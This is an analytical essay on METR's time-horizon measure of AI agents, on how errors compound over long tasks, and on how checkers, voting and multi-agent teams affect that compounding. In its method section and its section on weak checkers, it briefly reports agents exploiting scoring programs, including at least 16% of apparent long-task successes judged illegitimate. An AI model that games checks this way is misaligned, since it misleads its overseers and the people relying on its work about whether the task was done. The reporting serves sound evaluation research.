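The hours a person needs for a job often don't indicate how hard it is for a machine, though calling something an 80-hour agent assumes they do. Multiplying two thousand-digit numbers on paper would take a person weeks, while a computer does it almost instantly. Recognising a friend's face takes a person a fraction of a second, yet for decades computers couldn't do it reliably.

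Human time could still be a good guide within one kind of work, if the jobs that take people longer are usually the ones that machines fail. METR's time horizon depends on this being true of software tasks, and METR has published enough data for others to check it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Of these, 66 are very short, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and five are machine-learning research problems from another, RE-Bench. Fithian gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result, so the suite includes only work that software can score.

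METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR finds these people mainly through its staff's professional networks. They need a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and they must pass a qualification task. About four people typically attempt each task. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in two hours and eight hours give a task length of four hours. If nobody attempts a task or nobody succeeds, a researcher estimates the time.

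Next, the AI attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, with a scaffold that gives it tools. Reviewers check for runs in which the AI exploited the scoring program without doing the task. Each run then counts as a pass or a fail.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the AI's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses the h and β that best fit each model's results. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic, so it is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of t. On that scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty.

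Setting p to 80% and rearranging gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures from March 2026 were a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The first is 719 minutes, so (1/4)^(1/β) is 70/719, which makes β about 0.6. For a 100-hour task, t/h is about 8.3, and 8.3 to the power of 0.6 is about 3.5. The predicted chance of success is therefore 1/4.5, or 22%. The same curve gives a task length for any success rate:

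| Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19 seconds |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 22% | 100 hours |

The first and last rows of this table are unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the 22% in the last row depends entirely on the shape of the curve. If Opus 4.6 instead had the same chance of failing in every hour of work, a 12-hour horizon would imply a success rate of about 0.3% on a 100-hour task.

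### What a 12-hour horizon means

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are how long a person needs for the task, though people often take them to mean how long the AI can work by itself. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have to look up less. An agent might therefore finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours. An agent that runs for a week without achieving anything doesn't have a one-week horizon.

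The people METR times are also new to the task. A programmer who has maintained a piece of software for years could often make a change much faster than an equally good programmer who has never seen it. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, which may be much less than a long-serving employee does in that time.

An AI with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

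Other analyses also suggest that the task matters more than luck. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a count by Fithian and a co-author in which an AI's repeated runs on the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected by chance alone. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an AI has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs. Across models, this length was only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, it would be about 16 times shorter for an AI with a curve like Opus 4.6's.

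Human working time gives a rough idea of how an AI will do on a large batch of tasks, but it poorly predicts the result on any particular one. An AI can pass one task every time and fail another every time, even though each takes a person two hours.

It also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of success on most one-hour tasks, but always fails a quarter of them because they contain something it can't do. Its average success rate is 71%, so an hour is too long for its 80% horizon. But on a *typical* one-hour task, it succeeds 95% of the time. In an analysis by Moss that Zhao describes, switching between typical and average success changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. An employer who plans to give the model a mix of tasks should use the average, because the mix will include some that the model always fails.

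### From seven months to less than four

METR introduced the method in March 2025 with a suite of 170 tasks. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from seconds to about an hour. By the end of that year, the best models could do most of the tasks in the suite, so METR replaced it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, compares the two versions:

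| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for doubling time since 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023, so the figures for later periods are more informative. The new suite reduced the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although the models hadn't changed. METR also switched to new testing software, but found that this explained little of the difference, most of which came from the tasks and from chance. Progress looked faster because the horizons of recent models rose and those of older models fell. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that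 of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

The additional long tasks narrowed the margins of error. Under the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes, with a 95% range from 110 minutes to 21 hours. Under the new suite, it was 320 minutes, with a range from just under three hours to about twelve hours.

But the table also shows that METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the other 26. Fithian puts the share of estimated lengths at 29% for the whole suite, but that figure includes the 66 very short tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 96 of the 162 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench as having lengths based on human attempts, so about four in ten are estimates. The measure is therefore least directly tied to human working time on the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

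Those models soon became too capable for the new suite to measure well, too. Cotra gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The dataset had 19 software-engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably, which left few tasks hard enough to show where its limit was. In June, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do.

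On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks, including judgment tasks on which models did worse. Faisal's reported figures for the doubling time (3.6 months) and GPT-6 Astra's horizon (a working week) come from this update.

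As a rough check, Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra about seven months later. Going from 12 hours to 40 in that time means doubling every four months, which is close to 3.6 months. However, the result depends heavily on both horizons. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were seven and a half hours, well within its range, the doubling time would be 2.9 months. An error of a factor of two either way, which METR says was common with the January suite, could put Astra's horizon as low as 20 hours or as high as 80. A comparison between two models is therefore weak evidence of the rate of progress, and METR's trend is more reliable because it uses many models over several years.

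### How much of this depends on the analysis

In March 2026, METR published a note on the choices behind its horizon estimates. It had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In the note, METR looked for other problems.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting the curve to these failures makes it less steep, which raises the 50% horizon of the strongest models and lowers their 80% horizon. METR tested the effect by pretending that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

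Both horizons are calculated from the same two numbers, h and β, so they aren't separate measurements. METR warned in January that improving on very hard tasks could lower a model's 80% horizon. A model's raw results on one-hour tasks are a better guide to how reliable it is on them.

Other reasonable curves reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and some doubled their 80% horizons. METR compared the curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting how the models had done on it. Curves with the same slope for every model predicted best, and they put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at a little over eight hours.

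METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. That could mean the model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Most of the difference came from a handful of RE-Bench problems, which involve improving a program's performance, something Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

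The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Some of these errors cancel, but not among the tasks that appear longest, which are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated. One correction for this noise lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

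Fithian tested a more basic assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian fitted a curve that could bend but never go down, and used the same curve for every AI. The new version was better at predicting success on tasks not used to fit it. Human time was a good guide to difficulty for AI across the whole range, and most of the curve was close to a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat.

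The flat stretch may explain part of METR's January revision. Where the curve is flat, a small change in a model's measured ability produces a large change in minutes. The two versions of GPT-4 that METR re-estimated were on this stretch before and after the revision, and their horizons fell by 35% and 57%. Those falls helped shorten the doubling time since 2023. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since early 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

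Fithian doesn't challenge the exponential trend. METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the method doesn't force the horizons to follow that trend.

The latest check, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), reran the trend analysis without treating the human times as exact. Including failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, which makes sense because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish. If the times were consistently wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

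If every human time were 2.3 times too long, horizons of 10 and 20 hours would really be 4.35 and 8.7 hours, and the second would still be twice the first. Such an error would also make little difference to forecasts. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon would be off by about four months.

An error that changes with the length of the task wouldn't cancel in this way. For example, ErnestScribbler mentions that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which METR's public data can't rule out. If they did, the times recorded for hard tasks would be shorter than an ordinary expert would need, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. Overestimating the length of the longest tasks would have the opposite effect.

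ErnestScribbler's result also applies only to a fixed set of tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 moved by about 20%, twice the largest shift in the new check. The evidence for rapid exponential growth is strong, and a doubling time of three to five months is reasonable for the period since 2023. The evidence that a particular model has a horizon of 12 hours rather than 8 is much weaker.

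*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible growth curves to the results from Time Horizon 1.1. All four fit about equally well but make very different predictions. Anyone who uses the trend to predict when AGI will arrive has to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether AI will speed up AI research.

### Horizons in other fields

These figures come mainly from software. In 2025, METR compared fields and found that horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but that growth outside software was similarly exponential. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

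The reason is probably that human time measures only what is slow for people. A person filling in an online form finds the buttons almost instantly, but finding them can be the hardest part for a model. Reading 300 pages of documentation could take a person a day and the model a minute or two. Within software, broadly similar things are difficult for people and machines, so human time is a fairly good measure of difficulty. It is a poor measure for comparing software with computer use, because an hour of one can be far harder for a machine than an hour of the other.

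A field 40 to 100 times behind software would reach software's present level in about 19 to 24 months if it also doubled every 3.6 months. Forty times is 5.3 doublings, and 100 times is 6.6. Doubling that fast is less likely where developers can't easily generate practice tasks and check the answers.

Horizons can also differ within a field, depending on whose tasks are used. In early 2026, horizons based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's, although they were doubling at a similar rate, about every five months. For AI research, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the horizons that OpenAI and Google measure on their own internal work at dozens of times shorter than estimates on METR's scale.

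*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to the mathematical programming puzzles that Ought's relay players had attempted. It compares METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially as human time increases. The two curves rank the models similarly and give roughly similar horizons, so the choice of formula matters little for these puzzles. But the horizons depend on whose solving times provide the human baseline, which problems are in the set and which attempts are available for each model. The paper therefore treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark and warns against reading it as a constant of the model.

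One alternative to human time is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score and estimates each benchmark's difficulty from how AIs do on it. This avoids having to time people and makes it easier to cover many kinds of work. But the score is harder to interpret, as Fithian notes. An employer has some idea of what it means for an AI to do a day's programming, but can't tell from a score on an abstract scale which jobs the AI can take over.

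## Do small errors ruin long work?

If each step in a 1,000-step job has a 99% chance of being right and a single mistake ruins the result, the job has about a one in 23,000 chance of success (0.99 to the power of 1,000). This is a serious objection to treating long work as many short tasks, because the more tasks a project has, the more likely it is that at least one goes wrong.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements very valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for H, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s, when it gets each step right with probability p:

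H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps it can do with 50% success | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest job it can do ten times longer. Progress can still appear to have stalled, because the model's score on a test of single steps rises by less than one percentage point.

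The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of a mistake, that a mistake on one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake on another, and that nobody corrects mistakes. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only to illustrate the point, and none of them holds for real agents.

### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would need. The agent's success rate would then fall with task length as a radioactive substance decays over time, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life.

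This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, and the same chance of then finishing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing one stretch of work has a 51% chance of completing three in a row (0.8³). The exact ratio is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.322. By the same method, the 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

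Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the METR results that Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The second is about a quarter of the first, which Ord considered close enough to a third given how noisy the data were. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across the models it tested.

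The gap is even wider for Claude Opus 4.6. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it should have an 80% horizon of almost four hours on Ord's model, but METR's estimate is about 70 minutes. Both horizons have wide margins of error, so the ratio for one model could be misleading. But Metavert lists both figures for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026, and for all six the 80% horizon is between four and ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

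Occasional failures on very easy tasks explain some of this gap. But when METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counted those failures as successes, the gap was still about fourfold, wider than Ord's model predicts.

### What the wider gap means

A wide gap means that success falls more gradually with length than it would at a constant rate of failure. For Opus 4.6, the two curves give these success rates:

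| Length of task for a person | Constant rate of failure | METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 81% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |

The agent is therefore less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and more reliable on long ones. Anyone who builds a long project out of short tasks will need to do more checking of the short tasks.

One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant, above 1 if it rises and below 1 if it falls. The parameter was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

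The other explanation is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 40 hours. The failure rate is constant within each task, but across the whole set the agent's 50% horizon is about 3.9 hours, roughly five and a half times its 80% horizon of about 42 minutes. Hard tasks account for nearly all the failures on short work, while nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones.

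Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao has since proved that the curves can't distinguish between the two explanations. A curve like Opus 4.6's is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays the same or rises during each task. Zhao also looked at how often repeated runs of the same task agreed, and found no evidence that the failure rate falls. There were signs that it rises for some of the strongest models, but only under assumptions that METR's data can't confirm.

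Differences between tasks are probably a large part of the explanation, since agents usually get the same result every time they repeat a task.

Very high reliability is much harder to estimate. Opus 4.6 has a 99% horizon of about ten minutes under Ord's original model, but 19 seconds under METR's curve. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's kind of curve does, although both fit the data about equally well. According to Hamilton, telling such curves apart at the extremes could take more than 10,000 tasks. So nobody knows how long a task current agents can do with 99% reliability, which is a problem for any plan that chains hundreds of tasks together.

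### What checking adds

The calculations so far assume that nobody looks at the work until the end. Suppose instead that a checker examines each step before the next one begins, and the agent redoes any step that the checker rejects. The checker passes all correct steps and catches a share c of the wrong ones. If q is the agent's raw error rate, each attempt has three possible results:

- a correct step that passes, with probability 1 − q;
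- a wrong step that passes, with probability q(1 − c);
- a wrong step that the checker catches, with probability qc.

The agent repeats the step in the last case, so only the other two matter in the end. Together they have a probability of 1 − qc. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is therefore

error left per step = q(1 − c) / (1 − qc)

With a raw error rate of 1%, a job of 1,000 steps goes as follows:

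| Share of wrong steps caught | Error left per step | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 99% |

With a checker that catches 99% of mistakes, a job that would almost certainly fail usually succeeds, and the agent has to redo only about ten steps in a thousand. The checking may take much more work than redoing those steps.

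A good checker can make up for a very unreliable agent. Suppose an agent gets half of its steps wrong, and a checker catches 99% of the mistakes and sends them back to be redone. Just under 1% of the finished steps will be wrong. This is about as good as an agent that is right 99% of the time with no checker, though it takes roughly two attempts per step. The checker's quality can therefore matter more than the model's, at least when each attempt takes little time and compute.

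Longer jobs need much better checkers. A job of a million steps, with a 1% error rate per step before checking, has practically no chance of success when the checker catches 99% of mistakes. For even a 50% chance, the checker would have to catch about 99.993% of them.

Checkers sometimes reject good work too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that the tests in coding benchmarks can be too strict because they were written to validate one particular solution. If a checker catches 99% of mistakes but also rejects half of all correct steps at random, success on 1,000 steps falls from 90% to 82%, and the agent makes about twice as many attempts. This is tolerable, but it's much worse if the checker always rejects the correct answer to a particular step, because the agent can then get past that step only with a wrong answer that passes.

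### When mistakes aren't independent

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so an agent that gets a step wrong still has a 99% chance of getting it right when it tries again. This is reasonable for slips, such as copying a number wrongly, but not for things the model can't do.

Suppose the 1% error rate comes from ten steps out of 1,000 that the model always gets wrong. Trying again never produces a correct answer on those steps, and each retry gives the checker another chance to miss the mistake. The success rate is then zero instead of 90%. A sensible system would stop after a few rejected attempts and ask a person or a different model for help. Checking is still useful because it shows which steps need that help.

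A checker can also share the worker's blind spots. Two checkers that each catch 90% of mistakes will together catch 99% if their misses are independent. But if both are copies of the model that did the work, they may well miss the same mistakes, and adding more copies could help very little.

Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

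Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken about 69 turns.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors "self-conditioning" and suggest that it comes from training models to continue whatever text they are given, so mistakes in the text lead to more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem.

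Models trained to reason before answering didn't, and they could also do many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. At a constant error rate, GPT-5's figure would mean about one mistake in 3,000 steps, and Claude's about one in 600. On a test of single steps, the two models would have scored almost the same, at 99.97% and 99.84%.

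Even with reasoning, a model can still be less likely to get the same steps right when the task is longer, as Zhao found in an experiment on chains of simple sums. Each answer fed into the next sum, and the model received all the numbers at the start. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by about 32 percentage points.

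Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though for Qwen they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). The models are small and the task is artificial, so the effect may differ in size for agents doing real work. But the result undermines the assumption that a step is equally hard wherever it appears.

The same experiment also supports splitting work up. When Zhao gave Qwen steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th answer, its error rate fell back to roughly what it had been on the short chain. The fresh start removed the extra errors that came with length, but only because it began from a correct answer. Without checking, a new agent would start from any mistake the last one made.

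### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took splitting to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

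Leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves. Beyond that, their success rate quickly fell to zero. The paper's system, MAKER, solved the twenty-disk version without a wrong move.

MAKER gives each move to a new model run, which receives the current position but not the earlier history. This avoids self-conditioning and the penalty for length. Several runs each generate a move for the same step, and the system accepts a move once it leads by enough votes. It also discards answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format.

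Voting greatly reduces errors when mistakes are independent. Suppose each vote is wrong 1% of the time and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. If the system waits until one answer leads by three votes, the odds against the wrong answer winning are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. That gives a 34% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Waiting for a lead of four votes raises the chance to 99%. The number of votes needed grows far more slowly than the number of steps, so errors don't set a practical limit on the length of a task like this.

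Sinha and colleagues got a less encouraging result on the running-total task, where combining several answers from the same model didn't match the gains from using a larger model. Voting can't correct a mistake that appears in most of the answers.

The Towers of Hanoi is also unusually easy to split and check. The best strategy is known in advance, so no agent has to plan. The position of the disks contains everything the next agent needs, and it fits in a few lines of text. Each position has one best move, so correct votes always match. A simple program can also check whether a move is legal.

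Most long projects have none of these advantages. Two good programmers may write different versions of the same function, so counting matching answers wouldn't identify the better one. The current state of a half-finished program also doesn't include the reasons behind its design. In response to the objection that a short computer program could solve the puzzle, the paper explains that the puzzle was a testbed for methods that longer tasks will need. That is fair, and the experiment is good evidence that small errors don't have to accumulate, but it is weak evidence that the same method would work on a project that somebody first has to work out how to divide.

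### Strong and weak checkers

Mathematics has some of the strongest checkers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, far more than any referee could read.

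Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the proof was checked on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel, the core program that checks whether each step is valid, accepted them. A separately written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on and found no errors. If each of those had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected mistake, the whole proof would have only a 23% chance of being correct.

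Claude could make any number of mistakes while looking for the proof, because Lean would reject them. In the formula, c was practically 100%, so the raw error rate affected how much work it took to find the proof but not whether the final version was right.

Lean's results still need checking, because a valid proof can prove the wrong statement, and an invalid one might be accepted by exploiting a fault in Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with both risks. They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. They also ran several checkers written in different programming languages, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument.

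On the day the communities certified Alpöge's proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which a person had written in the ordinary way. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Ordinary mathematical writing relies on readers to catch mistakes, and a reader can easily miss one in 940 pages.

Lean checks whether a step is valid, but not whether it leads anywhere useful. A system could prove a million lemmas without getting closer to the theorem. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude's work, so the proof is strong evidence that AI can produce a very long piece of work without errors, but weaker evidence that it can direct one without help.

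Software tests are much weaker checkers. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests check whether each fix works. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether AI or a person had written each one.

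The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how subjective such decisions can be, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

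The results give a rough idea of how many mistakes the tests caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, passed the tests on 63 of 95 problems. If half of those 63 changes and all 32 that failed were unacceptable, the tests caught half of about 64 bad changes. When the error rate is low, a checker that catches half of all mistakes only halves it, which makes very little difference to a job with 1,000 steps.

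Whether a badly written code change counts as an error depends on how much later work builds on it. It may not matter in a one-off script, but in a program that agents will keep changing for a year, each confusing piece of code makes later work harder, even though the tests keep passing.

METR's finding is mainly about the tests, which pass a lot of work that a careful person would send back. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable changes. They had only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. The models were also from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

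Agents can also learn to pass a weak check without doing the job. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes to be illegitimate. Such errors are much worse than random ones for a system that keeps retrying until the tests pass, because each retry is another chance to find a wrong answer that passes.

### Right once and right every time

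Long work also requires an agent to get simple things right every time, and a single score may not show how often it fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), from researchers at Google, measures this with 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question.

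If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each try and its mistakes are independent, it has an 86% chance of being right five times in a row. The drop is therefore about what independent mistakes would produce over five tries. It matters even though it looks small, because an agent may need to do hundreds of equally simple things in a long job, such as reading a label or counting the rows in a table.

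People make careless mistakes on these questions too. The researchers gave each of 315 original questions to four people, who could use only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They built the final set from 136 questions that at least three of the four had answered correctly. Individual answers to those 136 were right 90.8% of the time, and the researchers attributed all the wrong ones to human error. The typical answer took about a minute. These results can't be compared fairly with the models' scores, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong and dropped those that too many people missed. But they show that human organisations complete long projects with workers who regularly make mistakes on one-minute tasks.

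People seem to be fairly good at recovering from such slips. The people in METR's original study completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant rate of failure, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that they might be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes, though he also noted that combining results from people of different ability would produce a similar pattern. Agents have been improving at this. METR compared failed runs in 2025 and found that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while older ones would repeat the failed action.

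An agent has to notice a mistake to recover from it, and mistakes may be hardest to notice in the areas where models are weakest. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped much less with these problems than with questions about text. An agent that misreads a button on a screen may therefore misread it again when it checks its work.

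## What happened when many agents were given one job

The Towers of Hanoi experiment combined a million tiny steps into one correct result, but the researchers already knew how to divide the puzzle. In early 2026, two companies gave teams of agents much messier jobs. Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, and agents at Cursor, which makes programming tools, wrote a web browser.

### A compiler built in short sessions

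*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust. No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a job by writing a small text file that named it. If two agents claimed the same job, the version-control software git made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' work, and a new session began with an empty context. The new session could learn about earlier work only from the code and from notes, which often listed failed fixes.

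After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing, the team had written a 100,000-line compiler. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites and could build Doom and, for three kinds of processor, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). If all 16 agents ran day and night, they worked for 5,376 hours, or about 2.7 hours per session. This directly supports the claim that short runs can add up to long work, because one programmer would have needed weeks or months to write the compiler.

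The agents had no internet access, but they had a great deal of help from tests, which took most of Carlini's effort. He collected existing test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks to prevent this. He also kept the test reports to a few lines so that they wouldn't fill the agents' context.

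The team got stuck on the Linux kernel. When there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could work on a different one. But building the kernel was a single huge test, so every agent hit the same bug. Each one fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini got round this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the fault was in that selection, and recompiling some of those files with GCC narrowed it down further. Each agent could then fix different bugs in different files.

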